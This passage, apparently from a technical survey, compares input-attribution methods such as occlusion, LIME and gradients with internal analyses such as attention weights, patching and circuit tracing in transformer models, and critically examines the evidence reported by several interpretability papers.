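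The framework also shows that a correct internal analysis determines what the input attribution should be, once the baseline is fixed, but a correct input attribution rules out only some internal analyses and is consistent with many others. In the toy model, removing $x$ lowers $y$ by 1 whether $y = 3A - 2B$, $y = 2A - B$, or $y = A$. This is why Geiger and colleagues hold that a method like LIME, taken alone, reveals nothing meaningful about the causal structure between input and output.

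## Attention heads compared with input perturbation

An attention head's weights add up to 1 over the tokens it can read, so researchers can compare them directly with the tokens' occlusion scores. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace did this for recurrent networks that classified texts and answered questions. The weights correlated only weakly with leave-one-out importance, measured by occluding one word at a time, and substituting very different weights often left the prediction almost unchanged. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year, in *Attention is not not Explanation*, that the conclusion depends on how explanation is defined, and that a fair test has to consider the whole model because a network learns its attention weights together with its other parameters. They trained networks to make the same predictions with different attention weights. Those weights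 were less useful than the originals in a simpler diagnostic model, so the existence of alternatives didn't show that the original weights were meaningless.

An attention weight measures how much a head reads from a token, but not what the head extracts or whether any later layer uses it. In later work, researchers therefore seldom treat the raw weight as a complete explanation. They compare attention with the results of interventions, block it and measure the effect, or use interventions to learn which heads to trust.

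Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, compared attention with patching in a two-layer transformer that classifies elliptic curves, a family of cubic equations, by a property called rank. Its input is a sequence of 128 numbers computed from the curve. The numbers at prime positions determine all the others, and attention correctly favoured them. Across 50 trained models, 198 of 200 first-layer heads attended more to primes than to the rest. But attention and patching ranked the individual primes differently. Konda patched the residual stream at each position between curves of different rank, over 200 pairs. Position 31 had the largest effect, 3.4% of the gap between the two outputs, but received less than 1% of the attention in the first-layer head that the paper compares with these effects. Position 11 received the most attention, about 10%, but its effect was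 below 1%. The comparison is somewhat unfair because a patch captures everything a position supplies, while the attention weights come from one head. The effects are also small and close together, so positions with similar effects could easily change order, but position 11 would be unlikely to move to the top.

### Resampling a line of reasoning

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., 2025) studies a much larger model, DeepSeek R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which writes out a long line of reasoning before it answers. The paper treats the model's own sentences as the parts of the input, since each sentence becomes input for everything that follows. It uses ten competition-style mathematics problems that the model solves 25–75% of the time, with one correct and one incorrect attempt at each. These 20 traces average 144 sentences, and the analysis covers only the sentences before the model has settled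 on an answer.

For each sentence $S_i$, they let the model continue 100 times from just after the sentence and 100 times from just before it, so that it wrote some other sentence $T_i$ in that place. A replacement with the same meaning reveals little, so they kept only those that differed enough, using a cosine similarity of 0.8 between sentence embeddings as the cut-off. The importance of $S_i$ is the distance between the two distributions of final answers,

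$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\big\|\;p(A)\,\big],$$

where $A$ is the answer with $S_i$ in place, $A'$ the answer without it, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. This is perturbation attribution by resampling, and the baseline is whatever else the model might have written at that point. It measures a total effect, because the model rewrites everything after the change.

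Bogdan and colleagues use the same continuations to measure how $S_i$ affects a particular later sentence. The effect is the probability that the later sentence (or a close paraphrase) appears with $S_i$ minus the probability that it appears without $S_i$. In a trace about the digits in a book's page numbers, a sentence stating a plan to count the 4's in the units place raised the probability of "Starting with the 4's" by 0.39. A sentence adding up all the 4's lowered the probability of a later re-check by 0.22.

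The paper compares these results with two internal measures, one of which only reads attention weights. For each of the model's 1,920 heads, it averages the attention weights between every two sentences and calculates how much attention each sentence draws from later ones, excluding its nearest neighbours. The paper calls heads that concentrate on a few sentences *receiver heads* and identifies them by kurtosis, which is high when a few values are far above the rest. A sentence's receiver-head score is the average attention it draws from these heads.

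The other measure, attention suppression, intervenes on the model by masking attention to one sentence in every head and layer. It leaves the written text unchanged and records how much the model's predictions for each later token change. Because the later sentences stay fixed, it measures direct influence, whereas resampling also includes influence that passes through the sentences in between. Suppression is closer to hiding a sentence from the whole model than to patching a particular head. Only the receiver-head comparison therefore compares an input attribution with particular parts of the network, and it uses attention weights rather than an intervention.

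| Measures compared | Mean Spearman correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling and receiver-head attention | .22 | .17 to .30 |
| Resampling and attention suppression, all pairs of sentences | .20 | .12 to .27 |
| Resampling and attention suppression, fewer than five sentences apart | .34 | .27 to .40 |
| Receiver-head attention and attention suppression | .19 | .10 to .28 |

The first row concerns a sentence's average effect on later sentences, in either direction, and not its effect on the final answer.

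### How much the modest correlations support

Bogdan and colleagues take these figures as support for their methods. They call the correlations between resampling and suppression substantial, arguing that the two methods capture partly different aspects of causality and that resampling is noisy.

The correlations are small but very unlikely to be due to chance. Resampling and receiver-head attention correlated positively in 18 of the 20 traces. If positive and negative correlations were equally likely, 18 or more would be positive about twice in 10,000 tries. A correlation of .22 means that the ranks on one measure account for about 5% of the variance in the ranks on the other (.22² ≈ .05). For nearby sentences and suppression, the figure is about 12%.

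Noise explains only part of this. About half the replacement sentences are too similar to the original to count, which leaves around 50 continuations with a replaced sentence, and the difference between two probabilities can then have a standard error of up to 0.09. Some of the effects listed in the paper are no bigger than that. But suppression involves no sampling, so for noise alone to reduce a true correlation of 0.8 to the observed .20, resampling would have to correlate with a repeat of itself at only $(0.20/0.8)^2 \approx 0.06$. The paper doesn't report this reliability, which could be estimated by splitting the continuations into two halves. Better evidence comes from the last row of the table, where receiver-head scores and suppression correlate at only .19, even though both come from attention in the same model reading the same text and neither involves sampling.

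The remaining explanation is that the methods measure different things, and the paper's case study shows how this can happen. The model must find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It starts towards 20, from five digits of four bits each, but the right answer is 19 because the leading zero doesn't count. Sentence 13, which proposes converting the number to decimal, has the highest resampling importance in the trace. The paper prints five replacements that the model wrote for this sentence, three of which led to a wrong answer. Yet the five links that the paper highlights from the suppression results start at sentence 12 (a doubt about the 20), sentence 32 (the decimal value) and sentence 43 (the result of 19), and none starts at sentence 13. Both results can be right, because once the model has written out the conversion, it can use the result in later sentences without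 attending to the proposal.

On this account, agreement should be higher for sentences close together, because fewer sentences lie between them to carry indirect influence. The rise from .20 to .34 is consistent with this but doesn't confirm it. Both measures probably fall with distance, and two quantities that do so will correlate even if they share nothing else. Restricting the comparison to pairs less than five sentences apart removes much of that effect, but perhaps not all, because the decline may be steepest there. Comparing only pairs at the same distance would be a better test.

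It's also unclear how much the .22 correlation depends on receiver heads in particular. Within a trace, the attention that two receiver heads give to the sentences correlates at .60 on average, compared with .45 for two randomly chosen heads. Most heads evidently attend to much the same sentences, so random heads might match the resampling results nearly as well, and the paper has no random-head control for this correlation. A sentence's position also affects its score. Attention is split among more sentences by the time a late sentence appears, which lowers its score, but late sentences are also closer to the text that attends to them, which raises it. The authors acknowledge this confound and say that exploratory analyses gave no sign that it invalidated their findings.

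They tested whether receiver heads matter to the model by removing heads and measuring accuracy on 32 problems. Removing 128 receiver heads made no significant difference. Removing 512, over a quarter of the model's heads, lowered accuracy from 64% to 28%, while removing lower-kurtosis heads from the same layers instead lowered it to 37%. So receiver heads matter somewhat more than other heads. This doesn't show that they carry the influence of the sentences they attend to. Showing that would require intervening on the connection between a sentence and a head.

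The two measures also agree only partly when compared by sentence type. Sentences that make plans or express doubt score high on both resampling importance and receiver-head attention, and calculations score low on both. Sentences that check earlier work score high on receiver-head attention but low on resampling importance. The agreement about calculations depends on the choice of perturbation. Bogdan and colleagues also tried an older method that interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer. By that measure, calculations are the most important type, and sentence 13 in the case study appears unimportant because the model has only proposed the conversion at that point and can't yet give the right answer.

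I would therefore take the paper's figures as good evidence of some shared structure and weak evidence for any particular link.

These correlations are too low for either method to confirm an individual link found by the other, yet the individual links in the case study come directly from the suppression results.

### One head against the whole model

In *Noise-Robust Quantum State Characterization for Remote State Preparation with Deep Learning*, Tang, Liao and colleagues (2026) compared an input perturbation with an intervention on a single attention head and got nearly opposite rankings. They trained a small three-layer transformer to reconstruct the polarisation state of a photon from noisy measurements. Its input has 13 tokens. Eight are photon counts for four polarisations, horizontal (H), vertical (V), diagonal (D) and right-circular (R), at each of two stations, named Alice and Bob.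 Four count simultaneous detections at both stations, and the last is the measuring time. The output metric is fidelity, which is 1 when the reconstructed state matches the true one.

Tang and colleagues scored seven groups of tokens in three ways on the same 346 held-out samples. For whole-model perturbation, they disrupted a group's values at the input and measured the loss of fidelity. The second score used the absolute values of integrated gradients. For the third, they masked a group inside head 4 of layer 3, so that no position could attend to those tokens through that head. The head redistributed its attention over the remaining tokens, and the other heads ran as before. They subtracted the average score for random groups of the same size from each score.

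Whole-model perturbation and integrated gradients correlated at 0.893. Both ranked Alice's D and R counts first and the full set of Alice's counts second. Masking within the head correlated at −0.536 with whole-model perturbation and at −0.679 with integrated gradients. The head depended most on Bob's counts, and masking Alice's tokens within the head did less damage than masking random tokens.

Integrated gradients and whole-model perturbation agree, and both count every route from input to output. Masking one head disagrees with whole-model perturbation and measures a path-specific effect, which is limited to routes through that head. Alice's counts, for example, can matter greatly to the result but reach it through other heads. Similarity in technique doesn't predict this pattern, since masking and whole-model perturbation are both perturbations, while integrated gradients relies on derivatives.

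However, the ranking of path-specific effects through one head could reverse the ranking of total effects, resemble it, or be unrelated to it. A reversal would make sense if this head handles Bob's counts and other heads handle Alice's, but testing that would require repeating the masking in the other heads. The interventions also have different baselines, because disrupted values still provide input to the model, while a masked token contributes nothing to the head.

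The evidence for the reversal is thin. Two of the seven groups are unions of others. Alice's counts combine her H and V counts with her D and R counts, and Bob's counts combine his in the same way. Even with seven independent items, the correlation would have a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{6} \approx 0.41$ by chance, so −0.536 is only 1.3 standard deviations below zero. The published 95% interval, −0.643 to −0.214, makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because it comes from resampling the 346 samples. It shows that the ranking of these seven groups is fairly stable, but not what other groups would give. Tang and colleagues treat the correlations as descriptive. They also studied only one head, which they chose because a deeper layer might capture more complex dependencies, so the result doesn't show how attention heads behave in general.

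Attention weights did not match the effects of masking here either. The strongest link in the head's attention pattern connected Bob's H and V counts to his D and R counts, at about twice the level for random groups. But masking the H and V counts reduced fidelity by 12.1%, compared with 0.6% for the D and R counts.

### Tracing an answer to its source passage

People who ask a language model questions about documents may want to know which passage an answer came from. Input perturbation can identify the passage by removing passages, but it needs many runs for each answer. Several methods use attention heads to avoid these runs, or trace how removing a passage affects the heads. The reported internal results agree with the effects of removal, but this agreement is weaker evidence if the method was fitted to produce it.

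Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, fitted it openly. Their method, AT2, scores a source $s_i$, which may be a token or a sentence, by a weighted sum of the attention it receives,

$$\tau_i = \sum_{\ell,h} \theta_{\ell h}\,\text{Attn}_{\ell h}(s_i),$$

with one coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$ for each head $h$ in each layer $\ell$. To find the coefficients they took 2,000 examples and ran 32 ablations on each, hiding every token of the context with probability one half. They then adjusted the coefficients until the summed scores of the visible tokens tracked the probability of the original answer. This costs about 64,000 forward passes, but only once per model. Afterwards, scoring a new answer takes less than half the time of a single forward pass. Hiding a token means masking attention to it in all heads and layers, so the coefficients predict the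 effect of making text invisible, which may differ from the effect of deleting it.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 by hiding the five highest-scoring sources and measuring how much the answer's log-probability fell. They also correlated predicted with actual effects over random ablations. Their benchmark was a LIME-style linear model fitted separately to each answer. AT2 did about as well as a linear model fitted on many ablations, and better than gradients or attention averaged over all heads.

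The coefficients are fitted to predict the effects of ablations, so predicting those effects well does not independently confirm that attention reveals what the model uses. But the fitting did not guarantee that the coefficients would generalize. Coefficients fitted on a general set of instructions worked about as well on news summaries and question answering as coefficients fitted on those tasks, and coefficients fitted to single tokens also worked for sentences. So there is a stable relation between certain heads' attention and the effect of hiding text, at least in the three models tested. Training starts from equal coefficients, which amounts to average attention, so the gap between average attention and AT2 shows how much the fitting adds. The gap is large for Phi-3.5-mini, a small model from Microsoft. When that model is asked about a kicker's shortest field goal in a football report,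 one of its heads attends to the three distances in question, while average attention gives its top score to a seemingly arbitrary token.

A large coefficient means that a head's attention is a good predictor of the passage's influence, but the head may not carry that influence itself. It could attend to the right passage while another head carries the influence. AT2 is therefore an input attribution that uses internal signals, and it would need interventions on individual heads to become an internal analysis.

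Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, did go on to the components. Their method, ARC-JSD, first removes one sentence $c_i$ of the context $C$ at a time and rescores the original response $r$ to the question $Q$:

$$\text{JSD}(c_i) = \sum_j \text{JSD}\big(p(r_j \mid C, Q)\,\big\|\,p(r_j \mid C \setminus c_i, Q)\big).$$

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric, bounded measure of the distance between two distributions. The method is occlusion with an unusual output metric. On three question-answering datasets and four models, it was about 10.7% more accurate on average than earlier methods at picking the sentence that the dataset marks as the source.

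The internal analysis removes the top sentence again and compares the output of every head and MLP with and without it. Li and colleagues convert those outputs into distributions over tokens with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output matrix to an intermediate result. They rank the components by how much their distributions change, and the top heads are mostly in the higher layers.

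The second half of the method analyzes only the sentence that the first half ranks highest, so it can't test whether that sentence is the one that matters. If the removal step picks the wrong sentence, the components are ranked for the wrong sentence too. The component analysis also misses information found only in other sentences. For example, one question asks for the home city of the grocery company that Tom Thumb Food & Pharmacy belongs to. The sentence placing the company in Boise scores 6.73 and the one linking the shop to the company scores 6.14, but the component analysis uses only the first. A component's output may also change without affecting the answer, so the ranking needs a separate check.

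Li and colleagues offer several checks, which differ greatly in value. One uses *semantic gain*, which measures how much closer a layer's attention or MLP step brings the decoded token to the one the model eventually produced. Measuring semantic gain doesn't involve removing anything, so a match with the JSD ranking would be informative. But the paper correlates each ranking with the average of the two, and any ranking correlates with an average that contains it. If two rankings correlate at $\rho$, each correlates with their average at about $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$, which is 0.71 when they are unrelated. The paper's table gives values from 6.65 to 8.06, apparently multiplied by ten. Read as 0.67 to 0.81, they correspond to a correlation between the two rankings of roughly −0.1 to 0.3. This estimate is rough because the paper compares only the top ten layers, but the table can't support the strong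 correlation that Li and colleagues infer from it.

The interventions are better evidence. Masking the ten highest-ranked heads shifted the response by 2.23 on the JSD scale, against 1.53 for ten random heads. The random sets varied widely (reported spread 0.76), so some of them probably shifted the response as much as the selected heads did. In Qwen2-1.5B, the smallest of the four models, ablating a single component also reduced attribution accuracy more when that component ranked higher. On 200 questions, weakening five top-ranked heads and MLPs whenever their semantic gain was negative cut the rate of answers that contradicted the source from 13.4% to 8.2%, while doing the same to random components cut it only to 12.7%. None of these outcomes were used to compute the ranking, so the agreement is an empirical finding. It concerns whether the components matter, and is little evidence of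 how their roles differ.

Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025), in *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, started with the model's internal components. They built 1,000 questions with contexts that contradict what the model learned in training. For example, one context places Vinson Massif, Antarctica's highest mountain, in Africa. They then used path patching to find the components with the largest direct effect on the answer when the model takes it from the context. Patching about ten heads together brought the answer's average probability below 5%. Ablating this circuit also lowered accuracy on three other datasets more than ablating a random one did.

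Their attribution method, ATTNATTRIB, uses the attention of a single head from the circuit. They chose a head whose attention over the context has low entropy, so it concentrates on a few tokens. For each token of the answer, the method selects the span of text that this head attends to most. The method has no coefficients to fit, and they did not use the effects of removing text to choose the head.

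Most of the evaluation compares the chosen spans with labelled ones. On HotpotQA, whose questions may require several steps through the documents, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) fell from 0.57 for one-step questions to 0.36 for five-step questions with Vicuna-7B, and from 0.59 to 0.43 with Llama-3-8B. The labels mark where the answer appears in the text, which may not be the text the model used. A smaller test compares the head with input perturbation. On 1,000 news summaries and 1,000 long answers, Basu and colleagues deleted the text that the head pointed to and recomputed the log-probability of the original response. It changed more than when they deleted the text chosen by rival methods. In one example, the model had traced the phrase "Bob's your uncle" to a prime minister who gave his nephew Arthur Balfour a government post. Without the attributed text, its explanation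 no longer mentioned the nephew.

This agreement is stronger evidence than AT2's, because the head was found by patching, while the test used deletion. But the task makes agreement easier to reach, because the models were copying their answers from the context. Any method that finds the copied words will pass a deletion test, even if the head it reads didn't do the copying.

The same paper contains a case where the head's attention is misleading. In a second set of 1,000 questions, a dash replaces the answer in the context, and the model answers "Antarctica" from memory. The head still attends strongly to the dash, so at its normal strength its attention looks much the same whether the model is copying the answer or ignoring the passage. ATTNATTRIB would mark the dash's position as the source, although the answer can't have come from there and deleting the dash would presumably change little.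 Stronger attention can still change the answer, however. When Basu and colleagues multiplied the strongest attention values in the circuit's top three attention layers by ten, 92% of the questions switched to an answer taken from the context.

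## Tests on behaviours whose cause is already known

Two methods can agree and both be wrong, and when they disagree, comparing them doesn't show which is right. If researchers already know what causes a behaviour, they can score each method against the right answer. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) did this for input attribution in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* They altered datasets so that they knew the correct attribution in advance, then tested saliency maps, attention weights and rationales (extracts that a model selects as the basis for its prediction), and found several deficiencies.

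### Planted decision rules

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to internal analysis by planting known rules in language models and testing whether interpretability tools help to recover them. Each model answers yes or no about a case described by ten fields. In one scenario the question is whether to buy a car, given its brand, colour, condition, price, fuel economy and five other properties. The other scenarios are choosing a film and spotting requests that violate a policy. The rule is a decision tree that uses between one and four of the fields, for example "yes if the car does at most 32 miles per gallon". For each rule they fine-tuned a copy of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, on 100,000 examples, and kept it if it followed the rule in more than 95% of validation cases. This gave them 720 models.

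A tool can look useful when it only reveals something that anyone could have learned by asking the model. To control for this, they trained a third of the models to state the true rule as their reason and a third to state a false one based on other fields. The rest learned only to answer. A short proof shows why this matters:

$$0 \le \text{Acc}^\star(D,V,W) - \text{Acc}^\star(D,V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac12\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}.$$

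Here $D$ is a set of cases with the model's answers, $V$ the model's stated reasons, $W$ the tool's output, $X$ a new case and $Y$ the model's answer to it. $\text{Acc}^\star$ is the best accuracy that any predictor could reach, and $I$ measures how much $W$ reveals about $Y$ beyond what $D$, $V$ and $X$ already reveal. The tool can't help predict $Y$ if $I$ is zero, and it may not help even if $I$ is positive, because a real predictor may fail to use the extra information.

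The predictor in these tests is a pair of language models. GPT-5.1 reads ten random cases with their answers, along with one tool's output on those cases, and writes a rule. GPT-4.1 then applies that rule to 90 new cases. Held-out accuracy is the share of new cases on which GPT-4.1's answer matches the fine-tuned model's. Field F1 compares the fields named in the rule with the fields that actually determine the fine-tuned model's answer. The table gives the results for the 240 models that had learned no explanation.

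| Information added to the ten answered cases | Held-out accuracy | Field F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 61.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 78.4% |
| Gradient norm | 77.9% | 73.6% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 62.1% |
| Sparse features, ranked by gradient | 74.9% | 63.2% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 60.2% |

The two gradient methods helped, but the sparse-feature and circuit-tracing outputs gave no reliable benefit. The same was true for the models with false explanations. When the explanations were true, prompting the model for its reason gave the highest accuracy, 81.8%.

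The gain in accuracy is modest. For comparison, Zhong and colleagues ran a program that samples decision trees, keeps those consistent with the ten answers and takes a majority vote. It reached 77.1% accuracy without access to the model's internals, close to the gradient norm's result. However, it had the advantage of being designed for a rule that was known to be a tree. The gain in field F1 is larger and better supported, since the same program reached only 68.0% on that measure.

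Accuracy understates how much information the relevance scores contain, because the agent also has to find the thresholds. One model's rule used colour, horsepower and drivetrain. The average relevance scores ranked those three fields highest, but GPT-5.1, which was instructed in that run to start with a simple rule, included only drivetrain and colour. With four-field rules, every agent's accuracy was between 57% and 61%, but the agent with relevance patching scored 22.7 points higher on field F1 than the agent with no tool.

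### Why the gradient methods won

The two methods that did best are both input attributions. The gradient norm is the size of the derivative of the logit difference between "yes" and "no" with respect to each token's embedding, summed over the tokens of a field. Relevance patching runs a modified backward pass with relevance-propagation rules and also scores each token. Despite its name, it does no patching here. Pando therefore compares gradient attribution with internal analysis. Gradient attribution has an advantage because the agent needs to know which fields matter, and this method directly gives it a number for each field. Circuit tracing gives it a graph of features, filtered and cut to about 200,000 tokens, from which it has to work out the fields.

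Zhong and colleagues partly separated the quality of the signal from the agent's skill by examining the scores directly. For 80 of the car models, they analysed the variation in each two-valued field's score across cases. They first fitted the field's identity, then added its value, and finally added whether the field was in the planted rule. This last step explained a further 55.5% of the variance in the relevance scores, 19.0% in the gradient norms, 2.3% in the logit-lens scores and between 0.1% and 2.1% in the sparse-feature scores. For the logit lens, the field's identity alone explained 46.8%, because some field names get higher logits than others whatever the rule.

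A second measure, over all ten fields, is how often a field scores higher in a model whose rule uses it than in a model whose rule doesn't. Guessing gives 0.50. Relevance patching averaged 0.90 and the gradient norm 0.85, while every sparse-feature method scored 0.50 or 0.51.

These results are strong evidence that the gradient scores track the deciding fields. They are weaker evidence against sparse features, because each field's sparse-feature score was either the number of active features whose automatically written label mentioned the field or the sum of those features' activations. In the version that ranked features by gradient, labels almost never mentioned a car field, so the scores could hardly have separated the deciding fields from the others. The analysis also left out circuit tracing, which Zhong and colleagues judged only by how well the agent did with it.

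### Perturbation as the answer key

None of the 18 agents used perturbation attribution, which the benchmark's rules exclude. In a separate experiment, a coding agent spent about 25 hours trying to improve on the gradient methods and proposed changing field values to see how the model would respond. The researchers told it not to use new or modified inputs. The restriction makes sense for measuring what internal access adds, since every new input also shows the agent another of the model's answers.

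Zhong and colleagues nevertheless used perturbation to define the correct fields. They resampled each field's value 10,000 times with the other fields held fixed, and counted the field as relevant if the model's output changed more than 1% of the time. This procedure recovers the fields of the planted tree. It is occlusion with a random replacement as the baseline, so a perturbation method with unlimited queries would get a perfect field score by construction.

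How well perturbation would do with a limited number of queries is an open question. If the rule depends on one two-valued field, a single case and ten edited copies, each with a different field changed, are enough to find it. Deeper rules need more queries, because a field may matter only for some values of the others. The models are public, so someone could count how many extra queries perturbation needs to match the gradient methods.

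### Could the old features represent the new rule?

The sparse features came from GemmaScope, a public set of dictionaries for Gemma 2 that predates the planted rules. They may well have missed something the model learned later, but how much they could miss depends on what the fine-tuning changed.

The fine-tuning changed only the matrices that produce the attention heads' *query* and *value* vectors. A head compares its query with a *key* vector at each position to set that position's weight, which determines how much of the position's value the head carries over. The MLPs did not change, so each transcoder still approximated the same MLP, though possibly on unfamiliar inputs. A rule learned through the queries would change where the heads attend, but an attribution graph takes the attention patterns as given. Circuit tracing could therefore miss part of such a rule even with perfect features.

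Some rules may need no new features. For a model that says yes to used cars, the existing dictionary already has features labelled as describing condition and as affirmative answers, and fine-tuning might only have connected them. Both features appeared in the output for one such model, but features for BMWs and specific car models scored higher, and nothing in the list identified condition as the field that determines the answer. A numerical threshold is more likely to need a direction that the existing dictionary lacks, and that direction would end up in the reconstruction error.

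The old features appear to have sometimes responded to the rule. The summed activation of features labelled as about colour averaged 58.7 in models whose rule used colour and 0.9 in the others. But these features separated the two groups with a score of only 0.57, so the difference must come from a minority of cases.

Zhong and colleagues also mixed ordinary text into the fine-tuning data, which should keep the activations closer to those the dictionaries had learned from. This made no clear difference. The sparse-feature agent reached 80.1% with web text and 82.5% with instruction data, while the agent with no tool reached 78.4% and 83.0%. The test did not include circuit tracing, and mixing in ordinary text could not add a feature the dictionaries lacked. Training a new dictionary on the fine-tuned models would be a more direct test.

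### One example that settles the rule

In *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) included input erasure, a form of occlusion, in their test. Their prompts teach a model a rule through examples, but nearly all the examples fit two rules. If two letters become four, the rule could be to add two letters or to double them. One example, in which three letters become five, rules out doubling. A good attribution method should give that example the highest score.

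They built five tasks of this kind and a simpler one about recalling a value, and fine-tuned six models with 2 to 27 billion parameters to solve them. They erased an example by masking attention to it in every layer, then measured how much this changed the model's preference for the right answer over the answer the other rule would give. They compared this erasure method with three gradient methods, with attention weights and with asking the model to name the most helpful example. They left LIME and SHAP for future work, and attention weights were the only internal analysis they tested.

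Erasure generally found the deciding example most often. Ye and colleagues regard this as partly a check on the design, since the tasks are ambiguous without that example. Among the gradient methods, the plain gradient norm tended to do best. Integrated gradients tended to do worst, possibly because it uses blends of the baseline and the real prompt that no longer pose the same task.

As the models grew, the gradient methods tended to get worse, while asking the model worked better. Adding examples to the prompt had the opposite effect. When the prompt for Gemma-2-2B went from 10 examples to 50 and 100, asking the model worked less well, while the gradient methods held steady or improved even though a random guess was less likely to be right.

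Even erasure often failed. In Gemma-2-2B, it ranked the deciding example first in 92.2% of the adding-or-doubling prompts but in only 50–56% of the prompts for the other four ambiguous tasks. Ye and colleagues found that the model has a default rule it follows without the deciding example. When choosing between the third letter and the odd one out, it followed the positional rule almost every time. When the default is also the correct rule, removing the example doesn't change the answer, so erasure finds no effect.

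If this explanation is right, erasure should score roughly 55% on a task with a fixed default. Each rule is correct in half the prompts, so erasure should succeed in one half and do no better than a random pick among ten examples in the other. On the three tasks with a nearly fixed default, it scored 56.0%, 50.3% and 50.0%. The explanation doesn't fit the task about adjectives and title case, where erasure scored only 51.1% although the default was about as weak as in the adding-or-doubling task.

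Where the explanation does hold, it is debatable whether erasure's score is wrong. Anyone with no prior preference between the rules needs the deciding example, but if a model would have given the same answer without it, a score near zero correctly describes the effect of removing it. A method can be right by this test's answer key and wrong by Pando's, or the reverse, because this key comes from the logic of the task and Pando's comes from the model's own responses to changed inputs.

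Written reasoning widens this gap. When Gemma-2-27B worked through the adding-or-doubling task step by step, erasure ranked the deciding example first only 11.3% of the time, about the same as chance, and assigned 82% of its total score to the reasoning text. Presumably the model gets its answer from that text, as in the base-16 case, without using the example again.

### The circuit for the Mary and John prompt

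Nobody planted the behaviour of GPT-2 small on the Mary prompt. Its cause is known in a weaker sense, through the interventions of Wang and colleagues. They started from the logits and worked backwards by path patching, asking at each step which heads fed the ones they had already found. In the running example, the 26 heads do the following:

1. At the second "John", *duplicate token heads* attend back to the first "John" and record where the earlier copy is. *Induction heads* supply the same information by another route, with the help of *previous token heads*, which carry "John" forward to the word after it.
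2. At the final "to", four *S-inhibition heads* (S stands for subject) attend mainly to the second "John" and pick up this record.
3. Also at "to", *name mover heads* receive the record through their queries. It steers their attention away from "John" and towards "Mary", which they copy to the output.

The circuit also contains *negative name movers*, which lower the logit of whichever name they attend to, and *backup name movers*, which take over when the main name movers are knocked out. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three main name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

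The circuit keeps 87% of the logit difference when everything outside it is knocked out. A harder test removes the same heads from the circuit and the full model and compares their behaviour. The two behaved alike after most removals, but a search for bad cases found sets of heads whose removal made the results differ by up to 3.09, nearly the whole effect. The circuit therefore describes the model's main mechanism well but its backup mechanisms incompletely.

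### Replacing each "John"

The effects of occlusion can be predicted from the circuit. Wang and colleagues did not report the effect of replacing each "John" separately, so all the values below except those in the first row are inferences from their results.

| Prompt after the edit | Repeated name | Expected logit difference, Mary minus John |
|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … John (original) | John | +3.6 (measured average) |
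| Mary and John … Mary | Mary | about −3.6 |
| Mary and John … Alice | none | near 0 |
| Mary and Alice … John | none | probably still positive |
| Mary and Alice … Alice | Alice | clearly positive |

If "Mary" replaces the second "John", the duplicate token heads detect the repeated "Mary" instead, the name movers shift their attention to "John", and the occlusion score is about 7. Using "Alice" as the replacement leaves no repeated name and so no basis for favouring either "John" or "Mary", which gives a score of about 3.6. As with patching, removing the signal has about half the effect of reversing it.

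Replacing the first "John" with "Alice" also removes the duplicate. But it takes away the "John" that the name movers would be most likely to copy, and the S-inhibition heads still read the second "John". The logit difference between "Mary" and "John" probably stays positive, although "Alice" is now a competing answer. The probability of "Mary" would reflect that competition, but the logit difference doesn't include "Alice".

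Replacing both Johns with "Alice" restores the repetition, and the answer is Mary again. Replacing only the second "John" should therefore lower the logit difference much more than replacing both. A version of LIME that always replaces both Johns together with "Alice" would assign the word little importance, because the circuit responds more to the repetition than to the name.

Patching supports this. Wang and colleagues replaced the output of the four S-inhibition heads with their output on related prompts, and found that the resulting logit difference was close to

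$$2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}.$$

$S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 if the heads carry the original information about the position of the repeated name and −1 if they carry the reverse. $S_{\text{tok}}$ uses the same values for the name itself, and is 0 for an unrelated name. Position has more than twice the effect of identity. The difference stayed at 2.45 when the position was intact and the name was random.

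When the patched output came from prompts with "Mary" in place of the second "John", the logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16. By symmetry, editing the prompt itself should bring it to about −3.55, so roughly 95% of the edit's total effect passes through the four S-inhibition heads. The input attribution and the internal analysis agree here, because the S-inhibition heads read the token with the large occlusion score, and what they read from it accounts for nearly all of that score.

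Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict the effect of an edit that occlusion would not have suggested. If the model relies on repetition, repeating the right answer should make it err more often. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt, the logit difference fell to 1.23, and the wrong name scored higher 23.4% of the time. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the difference was 3.64, and the wrong name scored higher 0.4% of the time. They concede that someone could have found such prompts without the circuit. They also don't fully understand why the prompts work, since the S-inhibition heads now attend to the second "Mary" as well.

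### Token scores and routes from one graph

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, used this circuit to test a method that produces both kinds of explanation. Their method, UNPACK, treats attention heads and MLPs alike, as a set of weights $\phi(S)$ that select from a set of values $U$. It runs the model once, holds the weights fixed, and passes credit backwards from the output. A component with credit $I$ divides it among its entries in proportion to what each one supplied:

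$$I_i = I \cdot \frac{\phi(S)_i\,\langle U_i, d\rangle}{\sum_k \phi(S)_k\,\langle U_k, d\rangle}.$$

For an attention head, the entries are the tokens it reads, and for an MLP they are neurons. $d$ is the direction in which the component pushed the output, and a floor under the denominator keeps the shares from becoming very large when positive and negative terms cancel. For a head, UNPACK then splits each share equally between the query, key and value, and passes each third to the earlier components that shaped them. The credit that reaches the embeddings gives a score for each token, and the routes are the paths that credit took. The token scores resemble relevance propagation, so they count as gradient attribution in this comparison even though UNPACK computes no derivatives.

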